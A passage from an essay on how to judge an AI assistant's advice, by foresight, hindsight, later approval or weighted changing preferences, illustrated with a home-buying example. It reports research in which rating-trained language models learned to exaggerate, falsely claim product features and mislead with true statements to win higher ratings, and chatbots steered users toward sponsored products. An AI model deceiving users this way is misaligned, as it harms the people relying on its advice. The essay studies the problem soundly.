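The count is more useful as a check on a forecast. If the 0.8 estimate was right, about 200 of the 1,000 Maras should end up worse off with the house than with the flat. If 350 do, the estimate was probably too high. But 200 doesn't mean the advice was bad, and a developer who recommended the flat to prevent those regrets would leave about 800 people worse off than they would have been in the house.

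### Why ratings at acceptance reward false hopes

When Mara rates the advice on the day she accepts it, she can only go by what she expects. In variant B she expects 68 from the house because the assistant gave her a probability of 0.8, although the evidence supports only 50. If the assistant had said 0.95, she would have expected 77 and might have rated the advice even higher.

This affects how assistants behave, because developers train them on such ratings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people, or models standing in for them, compare pairs of responses, and training makes the preferred kind of response more likely. If they compare responses before knowing the consequences, training can reward an assistant for raising hopes that the facts don't support, even if no one intends it to.

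Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose to collect the feedback after a simulated outcome. (The name stands for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation.) They divide events at time k, when the conversation ends and the user begins to act. From then on the user's utility is

U = Σ γ^t × r(s_t, a_t; θ)

where s_t is the state of the world at time t, a_t is what the user does, r is the resulting reward, γ is a discount factor below 1 and θ stands for the user's preferences.

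The foresight value is the expectation of U under the user's beliefs at the end of the conversation. The hindsight value is the expectation of U under a world model, which predicts what will happen. In variant B, the house has a foresight value of 68 and, under a world model that follows the evidence, a hindsight value of 50. The assistant can raise the foresight value just by sounding optimistic, but that can't raise the house's hindsight value if the world model isn't given the conversation. The assistant can still influence which home Mara picks, but not how that home turns out.

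In training, a simulated customer talks to the assistant and decides what to buy. The world model then generates the outcome, such as whether the product has the feature the customer needed. An evaluator compares the service of two shops only after seeing the conversations and their outcomes. The rest of the training is ordinary RLHF.

The world model need not be very accurate. Its errors add noise, but they don't depend on what the assistant told the customer, so the assistant gains nothing by exaggerating. The simulation does have to look far enough ahead. If it stops after N steps, the consequences it leaves out can change the comparison between two courses of events by at most

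γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and rewards that vary by at most 1, this limit is 9 when N is 0 (ordinary RLHF), about 1.1 when N is 20, and less than 0.05 when N is 50.

### What shoppers thought before and after they knew

Liang and colleagues tested the method mainly in a mock marketplace. Each scenario had three products, each with a price and eight features. The assistant could see the features, but the customer had to ask about them. The customer also had one absolute requirement, such as 8K resolution for a television. The customer's true utility was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that failed the requirement. For a product that met it, utility was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price the customer paid.

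Training on immediate feedback earned the assistant high ratings but harmed its simulated customers. One version of Llama-2-7B, a small language model from Meta, reached an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while its customers' true utility was −0.71. Training with simulated outcomes instead lowered the rating to 0.41 but raised true utility to 0.18. When the assistant's own small model replaced the much larger world model, true utility was still 0.12.

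In one scenario, a customer could buy one of two televisions with 8K resolution, at $1,860 and $1,438, or a third at $1,010. The listing for the third didn't state its resolution. The assistant trained on immediate feedback said the cheapest one had 8K, and the customer bought it. The assistant trained with simulated outcomes recommended the one at $1,438.

The researchers then recruited 200 people online and assigned them to ten scenarios, half with each version of an assistant based on Llama-3-8B. Participants asked about the products, decided whether to buy one, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it, with a return counted as regret.

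| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The immediate ratings barely differ, and they are slightly higher for the assistant that served people worse. For that assistant, they also had no significant correlation with true utility. The regret rate does rank the two assistants correctly in this case, probably because most of the regrets were about the same serious failure, a product without the required feature.

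The participants were role-playing, though. The researchers assigned their requirements, and "hindsight" was one fact about a product they never had to use. People who didn't buy anything learned nothing new, so they couldn't tell if they had missed a good product.

A similar gap caused a failure in training. A simulated customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and two models had them, at $950 and $770. The assistant, which had trained with simulated outcomes, said that only the $950 model had them. The customer bought it and it met the requirement, so feedback about the purchase alone would not have revealed the mistake. Yet its true utility was 770/950, or about 0.81, while the cheaper model would have scored 1. This is an ex post loss without felt regret. To prevent it, the evaluator would also have to know about the products the customer didn't buy. Liang and colleagues also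 ran a version with full information, which they call oracle hindsight, but people rarely have that in real life.

### Old models and misleading truths

The experiments used versions of Llama-2 (2023) and Llama-3 (2024) that were small even for their time, so the figures are a poor guide to how often current assistants mislead people. But the incentive doesn't depend on the model's age, since any assistant trained on ratings given before the outcome can get higher ratings by raising expectations.

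A follow-up paper, *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), examined how immediate feedback had changed these same models. When the product data didn't mention the feature a customer wanted, the share of responses claiming that the product had it rose from 20.9 to 84.5 per cent. When the data showed that the feature was missing, the share rose from 11.8 to 67.9 per cent. The models' statements had come to depend less on their internal probability estimates, which suggested that the models hadn't become much more confused about the products. Because the follow-up reused the models from *RLHS*, it helps to explain the earlier result but doesn't independently confirm it.

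After training, the most harmful statements were often true. The follow-up estimated how much several kinds of misleading language reduced the customer's utility. Paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements, reduced it by 0.49 before training and 0.89 after. Unverified claims reduced it by 0.53 after training. An assistant could palter to Mara by correctly telling her that her employer has allowed remote work for five years, while leaving out last week's notice recalling everyone to the office. Checking whether each sentence is true would miss this, but a record of how the assistant's clients fared would eventually show it.

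### Products that hide their faults

Outcomes are useful evidence only if the bad ones appear before someone evaluates the advice. Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2025), in *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation*, ask when a platform can profit from the delay. (The working paper of 2023 had the title *A Model of Behavioral Manipulation*.)

In the paper's model, a platform offers a user one product at a time and sets its price. Quality is either 1 or 0, and the user's gain at each moment is the quality minus the price. She can't observe quality directly. Only bad products produce bad news, at a rate γ, so the news proves that a product is bad. But if a bad product is "glossy", the gloss hides the fault until it wears off, at a rate ρ. One example in the paper is mobile games that attract players with sophisticated graphics and easy early wins.

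While no bad news arrives, the user grows more confident, and the platform charges exactly what she believes the product is worth. Suppose she starts at even odds that a product is good, and half of all bad products are glossy. If gloss never wears off, then after a long time without bad news her belief approaches

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 2/3

If the product is glossy, she is paying about 0.67 at each moment for something worth nothing. She believes she is breaking even, so she has no reason to regret it. Acemoglu and colleagues use the product's true quality to calculate her utility, so their measure still includes the loss.

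Without data on other users, the platform knows no more than the user does. It offers the product she thinks most likely to be good, and moves to the next when bad news arrives. With data from similar users, the platform can tell which products are glossy. Suppose it can offer her a glossy product or one without gloss, and she gives each an even chance of being good. The platform knows that the glossy product is bad and that the other has a 2/3 chance of being good.

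The product without gloss is clearly better for her. But it has a 1/3 chance of being bad, in which case bad news will probably arrive soon, and the platform will have to start again with another product at a lower price. If gloss lasts, the glossy product avoids this risk and its price keeps rising, so the platform earns more by offering it. If gloss wears off quickly, bad news about the glossy product will almost certainly come soon, and the platform earns more from the one without gloss.

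So the data always increase the platform's profit, but they help the user only when gloss is short-lived enough. When it lasts long enough, they leave her worse off. A larger range can then make things worse, because it is more likely to include a glossy product to push. (This last result requires enough products and a user who starts out with similar beliefs about all of them.)

If a house looks good but develops damp only in its second winter, an assistant that recommends it will do well on any survey taken after six months. The hindsight ratings in *RLHS* would have the same weakness if the simulation stopped before such problems appeared.

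In the model, the user doesn't realise what the platform knows. If she did, she could treat any unexpected offer as a warning, and Acemoglu and colleagues note that in one equilibrium the platform then couldn't use its information at all. For chatbots, *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that a short prompt from the user removed the effect of sponsorship on recommendations in all twelve language models tested, except when the sponsored products were harmful. The prompt protects only users who know to add it.

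There is less evidence on whether such steering leaves real people worse off. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), participants chose an ebook from a real catalogue in which a fifth of the books, picked at random, were sponsored. According to *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026), which summarises the results from 2,012 participants, a chatbot that argued for the sponsored books got many more people to choose them than search placement did, but its users were not significantly less willing to keep their book when offered a dollar instead. That is compatible with the model, because randomly sponsored books need not be worse than the others. Participants were to receive the book after the experiment, so they presumably answered before reading it, and their answers may reflect expectations as much as outcomes.

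### When the user's values change

*RLHS* and the Acemoglu model both treat the user's problem as a false belief. The utility formula in *RLHS* has a single θ, which stays the same before and after the choice. The simulated customers' prompts also specified their requirements, so the experiments couldn't show an assistant changing what a customer wanted.

The method can therefore correct Mara's expectations in variant B, but it doesn't address variant C. Because θ is fixed at acceptance, the house is still worth 80 to her in the simulation, so the result shows no problem with the advice. If the developer asked the real Mara a year later, she would rate the advice by her new tastes, and training would penalize a sound recommendation. In variant D she now values the house at 90 and the flat at 40, so she would give a high hindsight rating. Training would then reward the assistant for the material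 that changed her preferences.

*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the lead researcher on *RLHS*, does allow preferences to change. The study gave agents a memory of each simulated user's preferences, then replaced the users' preferences halfway through. In household tasks, an agent that could only ask questions before acting succeeded 54.1 per cent of the time before the change and 35.7 per cent after it, when an agent with no memory succeeded 44.8 per cent of the time. The first agent had stopped asking because its memory seemed to hold the answer already. An agent that also received corrections after its mistakes succeeded 70.5 per cent of the time before the change and 68.8 per cent after it.

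Later feedback can thus reveal that a user has changed, which helps the agent choose better next time, but the change doesn't make the earlier choice wrong. If someone who used to like Coke now prefers Sprite, the agent should start bringing Sprite, but it made no mistake by bringing Coke while the person still wanted it.

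## Judging the advice by whether the user later approves

Another way to judge a recommendation is to ask the person who accepted it. By this standard, the assistant's advice was good if Mara thinks, after a year in the house, that it made her better off, and bad if she thinks it made her worse off. This standard is ex post because it uses later information and later preferences, but it leaves the comparison to her. Nobody has to put numbers on the two homes or find out what evidence the assistant had.

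The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made this standard well known in their 2008 book *Nudge*. A nudge steers people towards an option by changing how the choice is presented, without removing any alternatives. Listing the salads at the top of a menu is a nudge, and so is enrolling employees in a pension plan they are free to leave. A recommender that puts one home at the top of a list does much the same. Thaler and Sunstein wanted nudges to make people better off "as judged by themselves". An intervention passes this as-judged-by-themselves test if the people it affects judge themselves better off for it.

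### The case for asking the user

Mara has to live in the house, and after a year she knows what that is like. When she accepted, she and the assistant could only guess how she would feel about the silence at night. Paul worries that people can't assign a value to an experience unlike any they have had, but this worry no longer applies once they have had it.

The test also gives authority to the judgement of the person who chose. Sunstein and Paul (2024), in *Freedom, Transformative Experiences, Law, and Testimony*, connect it with the liberal political tradition for this reason. They add that people may be uniquely placed to know whether their choices have made them better off. An evaluator who overrules a satisfied user has to explain how they know her interests better than she does.

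A user's actual approval is an unreliable test, since she may approve of a house only because she hasn't found the damp yet. In *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew (2022) therefore asks whether the person would assent afterwards if she had unlimited time to reflect, all the relevant evidence, and no biases or limits on her reasoning. A buyer who knew about the damp presumably wouldn't approve of the house.

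Someone then has to decide what counts as a bias. Suppose an adviser nudges a woman to raise her pension contributions from £140 to £200 a month, and she would rather not, because she cares far more about being happy now than in retirement. She will approve of the nudge if that preference is treated as an irrational bias and removed before she is asked, but disapprove if it is treated as reasonable and kept. As Pettigrew notes, there is no agreement about how much people may rationally discount their own future.

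A person can be glad of a choice without being glad that someone steered her towards it. If she wants to make her own mistakes, she might love a house she was steered towards and still resent the steering. Pettigrew therefore thinks the question should be whether she approves of the steering.

### Sunstein and Sugden on what the test means

The economist Robert Sugden argued in *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?* (2016) that Thaler and Sunstein switch between two readings of the test.

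On one reading, a person's judgement is whatever she would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Sugden calls these choices her latent preferences. This reading covers many cases, but others may attribute to her a judgement she has never held. Sugden imagines Bill, who eats a high-fat diet for years and always believes he is eating sensibly. An expert may be right that the diet is bad for Bill's heart, but Bill has never shared that judgement. Latent preferences may not even exist. If attentive, well-informed customers also pick different food when the cafeteria changes its display, removing people's errors won't reveal what they really want.

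On the other reading, the person admits she is failing to do what she wants. Thaler once took away a bowl of cashew nuts that was spoiling his dinner guests' appetites, and they thanked him. The guests judged themselves better off, but Sugden thought this reading applied to far fewer cases than the argument in *Nudge* required.

Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, replied by dividing the cases into three kinds. In the simplest kind, people have a clear preference beforehand and need help to act on it. In one of his examples, Luke has heart disease and wants to take his medicine but sometimes forgets, so he is glad to get text messages from his doctor. Sunstein compares such help to a GPS device, which finds the best route to a destination the driver has chosen.

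Other cases involve self-control. Ted smokes, wishes he didn't, and quits after the government puts graphic warnings on cigarette packets. He is glad of the warnings, and Sunstein supposes he would have welcomed them beforehand too. Sunstein surveyed about 200 people online, and 70 per cent said they had a self-control problem, large or small. Sugden answered that this was a very low threshold, and that the question's opening words, "Many people believe", were themselves a nudge. He would rather count the people who use tools to restrain themselves. At a British betting firm with 2.7 million online users, gamblers used a "panic button" to lock themselves out of about 3,000 accounts a week, or roughly one in 900. That count leaves out gamblers who know they have a problem but never press the button.

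In the hardest cases, the nudge itself produces the preference. For example, an employee would like and keep her default health plan whether it was cheap and basic or expensive and comprehensive. Similarly, Thomas can't decide whether to have an operation, and he will follow his doctor's advice either way if the doctor stresses what he could lose by not following it.

Sunstein concedes that the test can't settle which of the two health plans is better, because the employee would approve of either. In such cases, he says, one has to examine people's welfare directly or look at what informed people select when they choose actively. But the test can still rule out some nudges. Gretchen enjoys high-calorie lunches until her employer moves the salads to the front of the cafeteria, and then she enjoys salad. If she had disliked the salad, the new layout would have failed the test. Sunstein also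 denies that the test was meant to show that nudges aren't paternalistic. He and Thaler accept that they are mild paternalists, and the test limits what a paternalist may do.

In his rejoinder, Sugden objected that Sunstein could not assume that the approval would last. Suppose Thomas agrees to the operation after his doctor describes the benefits. Shortly before the operation, he reads a medical website that emphasizes the risks, and now he wishes he had refused. His judgement about what makes him better off depends on the context, so nobody can apply the test without first deciding which context counts. Sugden thinks this forces Thaler and Sunstein to rely on latent preferences again, with all the problems they involve.

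Mara might likewise answer yes if a survey opens with photographs of her garden, and no if it first asks how many hours she spent on trains last month.

Sunstein's comment came before this rejoinder, so it doesn't answer it. He later concedes part of the point for life-changing decisions. In *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) hold that the test gives no unique answer about transformative experiences, because people might be happy whichever way they choose. They think evidence about welfare may settle such cases, although there are serious questions about whether anyone can compare the alternatives.

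A partial fix would be to count users as approving only if they approve in every context where it would be fair to ask them. After a year, Mara knows both the garden and the trains, so her answer may be steady enough for this test. Thomas has not yet had the operation and is much easier to sway. If a user's answers still conflict, we can't use this test to judge the advice.

### Judging by opportunities

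In *The opportunity criterion* (2004), Sugden proposes judging economic arrangements by the opportunities they give people, whether or not those people's preferences are coherent. He bases this on the idea that opportunity and responsibility have moral value. His approach avoids asking what people really prefer.

Sugden (2007), in *The value of opportunities over time when preferences are unstable*, argues that the opportunity to make a series of individually reasonable choices is valuable even if the series ends in a clear loss. Suppose Mara's tastes keep shifting, and she moves from the flat to the house and back, paying for a van each time. She ends up where she started with less money, but by Sugden's criterion it was still good that she could make each move. The economist Christian Schubert objected that people may want to limit their future options in order to develop themselves. Sugden,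 in *Opportunity and Preference Learning*, replied that such wishes are less common than Schubert suggests.

By this criterion, a recommender does well if it widens its users' choices and badly if it narrows them. An assistant that finds Mara five homes she would never have come across has helped her, even if she regrets the one she picks. It has served her badly if it leaves the flat off her list, even if she loves the house. A right to cancel within the first year would also count in the assistant's favour. In variant C, Mara was free to take either home, so the assistant did nothing wrong, which seems right.

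The criterion is less help with B and D. In B, the assistant gave a wrong probability, but both homes remained available. One could reply that someone with a false picture of her options has fewer real opportunities. That reply doesn't apply to D if everything the assistant told Mara was true, because she was free to take the flat and stopped wanting it. Sugden's economic model also relies on traders competing with one another to profit from people's inconsistent choices, and on one interpretation the overall effect is benign. A user who gets all her recommendations from one assistant isn't protected by that competition.

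### The parent who is glad

Pettigrew tests later approval on a case he calls Happy Parent. A man without children values his present life at 12 and life as an adoptive parent at 8. He likes having time for his friends and for volunteering. He knows from talking to parents that adopting would probably reverse his preference. The government nudges him to adopt, and he does. Once the child arrives, he values being a parent at 128 and being childless at 4, and he is glad of the nudge.

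The nudge passes the as-judged-by-themselves test, but it seems wrong. Thaler and Sunstein mostly defend nudges as a way to help people reach goals they already have. This nudge steered a man into a life he didn't want, and the government knew that living it would make him want it. An obvious fix is to ask him both before and after. Pettigrew goes on to weigh the man's earlier values against his later ones, which can still make the nudge acceptable.

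Not everyone will feel that the nudge was wrong, since the man is very happy and might resent being told he was mistreated. But his approval was predictable whichever way the government pushed, so it can't show that the government was right to prefer one life for him over the other. If the government had encouraged him to stay childless, he would have kept his old values and been content with that too.

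### "I'll be glad I did it"

People often decide what to do by predicting what they will approve of later. Someone leaves a warm sofa to go for a run because she knows she will be glad she did. Pettigrew points out that the as-judged-by-themselves test applies essentially the same reasoning to another person, since a nudge passes if the person nudged would be glad that someone did it. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, asks when such reasoning is sound.

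It seems sound when Harman decides to work on a paper instead of going to a film. It seems unsound when a fourteen-year-old girl considers having a baby now. She can correctly predict that she will love the child and be glad, but she should still wait. To find the mistake, Harman sets out the reasoning in full, roughly as follows:

1. I will be glad I made this choice, and my gladness will be reasonable and won't come from misleading evidence.
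2. If someone can reasonably predict that she will reasonably prefer something later, when her knowledge and judgement are no worse than now, she should prefer it already.
3. So I should prefer this choice now.
4. So I should make it.

Harman rejects the objection to premise 1 that a mother's love clouds her judgement. A woman who had a child at fourteen may accept that things would have gone much better if she had waited and had a different child, yet still be reasonable in not wishing she had waited.

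Harman rejects premise 2 instead, which she calls Reflection for Desires. The woman's preference is reasonable because she loves a particular child. At fourteen she doesn't love him yet, so she lacks that reason, even if she can predict that she will have it later. A matching principle for beliefs is more plausible, because the goal of belief is always truth, which doesn't change, while the preferences that are reasonable for us change with the people we love.

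In Pettigrew's version of such a case, Deborah has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will have an extremely high chance of an aggressive cancer at about forty. Waiting three months would remove the risk. But if she conceives now, she will probably be glad she did, because waiting would have given her a different child. The as-judged-by-themselves test would therefore allow someone to nudge Deborah into conceiving now.

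Measuring how strongly people approve doesn't solve the problem. Harman describes a mother of four who is barely coping and knows that a fifth child would make the whole family considerably worse off. She would be glad if she stopped at four, but more intensely glad if she had the fifth, because love stirs stronger feelings than prudence does. A user's five-star rating may reflect her attachment to the result rather than the quality of the advice.

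Suppose Mara joins the village choir and meets her partner there. She may then never wish she had taken the flat, even if the house is damp and the assistant picked it at random. Had she taken the flat, she might have met someone else and been equally glad of that. People can also approve of a choice because they can't identify with the person they would otherwise have become. Harman imagines joining the Army Reserves, becoming tougher and more respectful of authority, and then valuing those changes. She argues that this foreseeable approval is not a good reason to join, though she grants that the mistake is harder to see in this case.

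Harman still thinks approval is usually good evidence. The same fact often makes a choice better and makes the person glad she made it, as when she finishes the paper. Mara's approval of the house is evidence for the advice if she approves because she sleeps well and the roof doesn't leak, but not if she approves only because of the choir. An evaluator therefore needs to know why users approve as well as how many do.

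### Avoiding what one expects to regret

A related principle looks ahead and forbids choices that one expects to regret. Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, takes it from Edith Piaf's song and holds that a rational person should not be able to foresee that she will regret her decisions. His precise version, Desire Reflection, is

Des₁(X) = E₁[Des₂(X)]

Des₁(X) is how desirable X is to a person now, and Des₂(X) is how desirable it will be to her later. E₁ is the average of the possible later values, each weighted by how probable she now thinks it is.

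The principle permits a risk of regret because it uses an average. When Mara accepts the house, she knows there is a 0.2 chance that she will later wish she had chosen the flat. But the possible later values of the house average 68, which is what it is worth to her now.

Knowing that you will later wish you had chosen differently is sometimes no reason against a choice. *Why You'll Regret Not Reading This Paper* (Schroeder, 2018) discusses a case in which flood water threatens ten miners, who are all in shaft A or all in shaft B. Blocking the right shaft saves all ten, blocking the wrong one drowns them all, and blocking neither saves nine. Someone who doesn't know where the miners are should block neither, although she knows that she will later find out and think she should have blocked the shaft they were in. Desire Reflection also supports blocking neither, because at even odds blocking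 either shaft saves five miners on average.

Arntzenius supports his principle with an example in which you have ordered orange juice for breakfast the day after tomorrow. Today you would pay 10 cents to change the order to coffee, and you know that tomorrow you would pay 10 cents to change it back. A merchant could take 20 cents from you and still bring you orange juice. You could avoid this loss by refusing the first switch, but Arntzenius still thinks there is something worrying about such foreseeable reversals.

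The principle can fail when people foresee a change in their tastes. Arntzenius allows tastes to change, so you may like bananas today and know that you will prefer oranges tomorrow. But you may not want a banana for tomorrow's lunch while knowing that tomorrow morning you will want an orange for it. This is sensible for fruit, because you will eat the lunch after your tastes have changed. But suppose Mara has to choose a home for ten years and knows that after five her tastes will shift as in variant C, wherever she lives. She now prefers ten years in the house, and she will later wish that she had spent all ten in the flat. Desire Reflection requires her to want the flat already, which ignores what she wants during the five years before her tastes change.

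Arntzenius's other argument doesn't support going that far. He says you should follow the advice of a friend who shares your aims but knows more than you do, and that a better-informed future self is like that friend. But Mara's future self in C has different aims. Arntzenius relies only on a weaker principle, which forbids foreseeable reversals that come from new evidence alone, so it doesn't apply to C.

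Harman notes that her examples don't refute a rule against choosing what you foresee you will regret, since the girl will be glad whichever way she decides. The rule would fail if people could have reasonable aversions that work like their reasonable attachments, because someone could then do what was best in every way and still reasonably wish she hadn't. Harman leaves open whether such aversions exist. Joyce, in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, goes further and holds that a person can rationally choose what she knows she will regret.

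Some people want to avoid regret for its own sake. Schroeder imagines Crystal, a doctor applying for further training, who ranks a famous hospital first although she prefers two others. She does this because, if she went elsewhere and it was a disaster, she would deeply regret not having tried the famous one. She still hopes to get her second choice. Schroeder finds this intelligible, because people want to be at peace with the decisions that shape their lives. An adviser should take the wish to avoid regret seriously, but Crystal already has that wish when she decides, so the ex ante standard includes it.

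### What the test implies for Mara

| Variant | Does Mara judge herself better off for the advice? | Did the assistant do wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| A: remote work ends | No | No |
| B: wrong probability | Yes if remote work continues, no if it ends | Yes |
| C: her tastes shift | No | No |
| D: the assistant's material shifts her tastes | Yes | Yes |

If Mara's disapproval is supposed to show that the assistant did wrong, the test gives the correct answer only when remote work ends in B. The mistakes in A and B come from luck, so averaging over many users would reduce them, but it wouldn't help with C or D, because everyone in her position would give the same misleading answer.

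A defender of the test could say that Mara is answering the wrong question in C. She no longer likes the house, but she might agree that the assistant was right to recommend it to the person she was then. The distinction is fair, but to make it she has to apply the ex ante standard herself and ignore how things turned out, and the experiments on outcome bias suggest that people find this difficult.

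For D, the defender could insist on Pettigrew's ideal conditions. Mara would then know that she used to prefer the flat by 60 to 50 and that the assistant's material changed this. She might well object to having been steered, and the assistant would fail. But she might also be grateful, like the happy parent, and the assistant would pass.

The defender might accept that result, arguing that Mara knows everything relevant, has had time to think, and is glad, so anyone who calls her worse off is siding with preferences she no longer has. This is a good answer to the claim that she is worse off, but it does little to answer the charge that the assistant treated her badly. The assistant might have made her just as grateful for the flat by showing her different pictures. And if it chose the house because a developer was paying commission, that was a bad reason even though she is now grateful.

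Sunstein admits that approval may not be entirely comforting when the intervention produced it, and recalls the end of Orwell's *1984*, where the hero has come to love Big Brother. He suggests looking at what informed people actively choose. That would probably favour the flat for someone with Mara's original values, but it would also mean overruling the Mara who now lives in the house and likes it.

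## Weighing earlier preferences against later ones

Under a stricter test, a recommendation is good only if the user favours it both before and after accepting it. The nudge in Happy Parent would fail this test because the man at first valued the childless life at 12 and adoption at 8.

### Approval before and after

Pettigrew's *Nudging for changing selves* challenges this test with a case called Unhappy Parent. Suppose a man slightly prefers to adopt, valuing life as a parent at 128 and life without children at 120. After adopting, he values his life as a parent at only 12, though he would value being childless even less. The choice passes the test because he favours adoption both before and after. Yet if he had not adopted, he would have continued to value his life at 120.

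The test misses this loss because it considers only which option he prefers at each time and never compares the 12 with the 120. Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for changing selves*, discusses a man who would prefer being married whether or not he married, but who would hate his married life and love his single one. Bykvist takes it as obvious that staying single is the prudent choice. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist argues that a view risks incoherence if it lets preferences determine what is better for us and desires determine what is good for us. The marriage case suggests why, since the man's preferences would make the married life better for him even though his desires would make it bad and the single life good.

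Sometimes no option passes the before-and-after test. Cheragh, a character in Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018), is deciding whether to write a novel. If she writes it, her literary standards will rise, the book will fall short of them, and she will wish she hadn't written it. If she doesn't, she will keep her present standards, know that the book would have met them, and wish she had written it. In variant C, Mara similarly favours the house at acceptance and the flat a year later, so neither home passes, however small the change in her tastes.

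### Adding up a whole life

Pettigrew's own method treats a person as a group whose members are her selves at different times, or a "corporate entity", as Pettigrew puts it in a later summary. One begins by describing each history that an option might lead to, including how the person's values develop in it. Next, one asks how much each of her selves in that history values it as a whole. Each self then gets a weight between 0 and 1, with the weights adding up to 1, and the value of the history is the weighted sum:

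V(h) = α₁U₁(h) + α₂U₂(h) + … + αₙUₙ(h)

Here h is the history, Uᵢ(h) is its value to the self at time i, and αᵢ is that self's weight. If an option could lead to several histories, one averages their values, weighted by the probability the person now gives each history.

Pettigrew explains why we should average values, but not beliefs, across selves. Someone who chooses for a group may rely on her own beliefs if she has taken the other members' evidence into account, because all the members want beliefs to be accurate. The others could fairly complain if she relied on her own desires, because people can want different things without any of them being mistaken.

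Only the preferences of the selves who live through a history count in evaluating it. The happy parent values childlessness at 4, but that value doesn't count because he never leads a childless life while holding that view. Bykvist likewise concludes about prudence that how you would have felt about a life you never led is irrelevant.

Pettigrew applies the method to both prospective parents, giving the earlier self a weight of 3/4 and the later self a weight of 1/4. If they stay childless, their values don't change.

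| | Adopt | Stay childless |
|---|---|---|
| Happy Parent | 3/4 × 8 + 1/4 × 128 = 38 | 12 |
| Unhappy Parent | 3/4 × 128 + 1/4 × 12 = 99 | 120 |

The method gives the right verdict in Unhappy Parent, but it now implies that the nudge in Happy Parent is acceptable. That second verdict isn't sensitive to the exact weights. Staying childless comes out ahead only if the earlier self gets more than 116/120, or about 97 per cent, of the weight. Even if the earlier self gets 3/4 of the weight, adoption comes out ahead if the man later values it at more than 24.

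Someone who still objects to the nudge could doubt that parenthood is worth 128 on the scale that put his old life at 12. Or they could accept the sum and still say that the government wronged him by steering him, however good his life became. A total of this kind doesn't measure how the government treated him.

### The house and Mara's new tastes

In variant C, Mara first values the house at 80 and the flat at 60, and later values them at 50 and 75. Let w be the weight of her earlier preferences and 1 − w the weight of her later ones. Before applying the formula, we need to know whether her tastes would also have changed if she had lived in the flat.

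Suppose they would have changed anyway. Then

V(house) = 80w + 50(1 − w)

V(flat) = 60w + 75(1 − w)

and the house wins only if w is more than 5/9. But if living in the house caused the change, Mara would have kept her old tastes in the flat and gone on valuing it at 60. The flat then scores 60 whatever the weights, and the house beats it once w is more than 1/3.

If Mara's earlier and later preferences count equally, the verdict on the assistant's advice depends on what caused her to change. The house scores 65 either way, while the flat scores 67.5 if she would have changed anyway and 60 if only living in the house could have changed her. The flat scores lower in the second case because it is worth 75 only to someone who has acquired a taste for town life. Without the house, Mara would have gone on liking the flat only moderately, as she did at the start. That seems a fair account of what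 she missed, though it looks perverse that the assistant gets a better mark when its own recommendation led to the regret. This account also relies heavily on comparing numbers between a Mara who changed and one who didn't.

### Changes the assistant could have foreseen

The ex ante standard required the assistant to tell Mara about a likely change in her tastes, but didn't settle how much the change should count in the recommendation. The weighted method can. Let q be the probability, on the evidence at acceptance, that her tastes will shift wherever she lives. If they stay the same, the house leads by 20. If they shift and both sets of preferences count equally, it trails by 2.5. The house was the right recommendation as long as

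20(1 − q) − 2.5q > 0

which means as long as q was below 8/9. For other weights the limit is 4 / (9(1 − w)):

| Weight of earlier preferences | The house is right if q is below |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.44 |
| 1/4 | 0.59 |
| 1/2 | 0.89 |
| more than 5/9 | any value |

These figures assume that remote work is secure, as it turned out to be in C. For an assistant that could give this a probability of only 0.8, the house leads by 8 if Mara's tastes stay the same and, with equal weights, trails by at least 8.5 if they shift. The house is then the better choice only if q, the probability of a shift, is below about 0.48, a lower limit than when remote work is secure.

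The change in Mara's tastes doesn't by itself make the recommendation bad. If one person in ten in her position comes to prefer the town, the house was the right choice and Mara was unlucky in how her tastes changed, much as she was unlucky with her employer in variant A. If nineteen in twenty do, and the assistant could have found that out, it should have recommended the flat unless Mara gave her earlier preferences more than about 53 per cent of the weight. If it wrongly recommended the house, its developer can't excuse that by saying that people's tastes are their own affair.

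A likely change in preferences is also a reason to recommend something reversible. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit suggested that people facing a big decision take small steps, such as living together before marrying, to get a sense of the life and of the person they would become. Strohmaier and Messerli observe that nobody can try out having a child this way. But Mara could rent a house for three months, and an assistant that gave q a high value should suggest it.

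### Should only one set of preferences count?

Bricker holds in *Prudence* (1980) that whether someone lived prudently depends on his own concept of the good. He notes that this is difficult to apply because the concept keeps changing. A simple solution is to give one set of preferences all the weight.

Isaacs, whose view Strohmaier and Messerli discuss, would use only the preferences a person has when she chooses. One argument for this is that to choose rationally is to find the means to one's ends, so a person can't be irrational for ignoring ends she hasn't yet adopted. Another is that people can't predict how they will change, but this goes too far, because other people's experience gives some guidance. Strohmaier and Messerli cite a survey by Geißler and Laude in which about a fifth of parents regretted becoming parents, so someone thinking of having a child can at least roughly estimate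 the chance of regretting it.

A better argument is that present preferences often already include concern for the future. Strohmaier and Messerli imagine Luke, who realises that he will want to retire and go fishing, and so may start saving more. Counting his future wishes separately would count them twice. Likewise, if Mara had already lowered her score for the house to 80 because she might tire of it, the evaluator shouldn't subtract for that again. But Luke might instead despise the idle man he expects to become, and save less to thwart him. His present preferences would then give his future self no protection, and an adviser who used only those preferences would help him save less.

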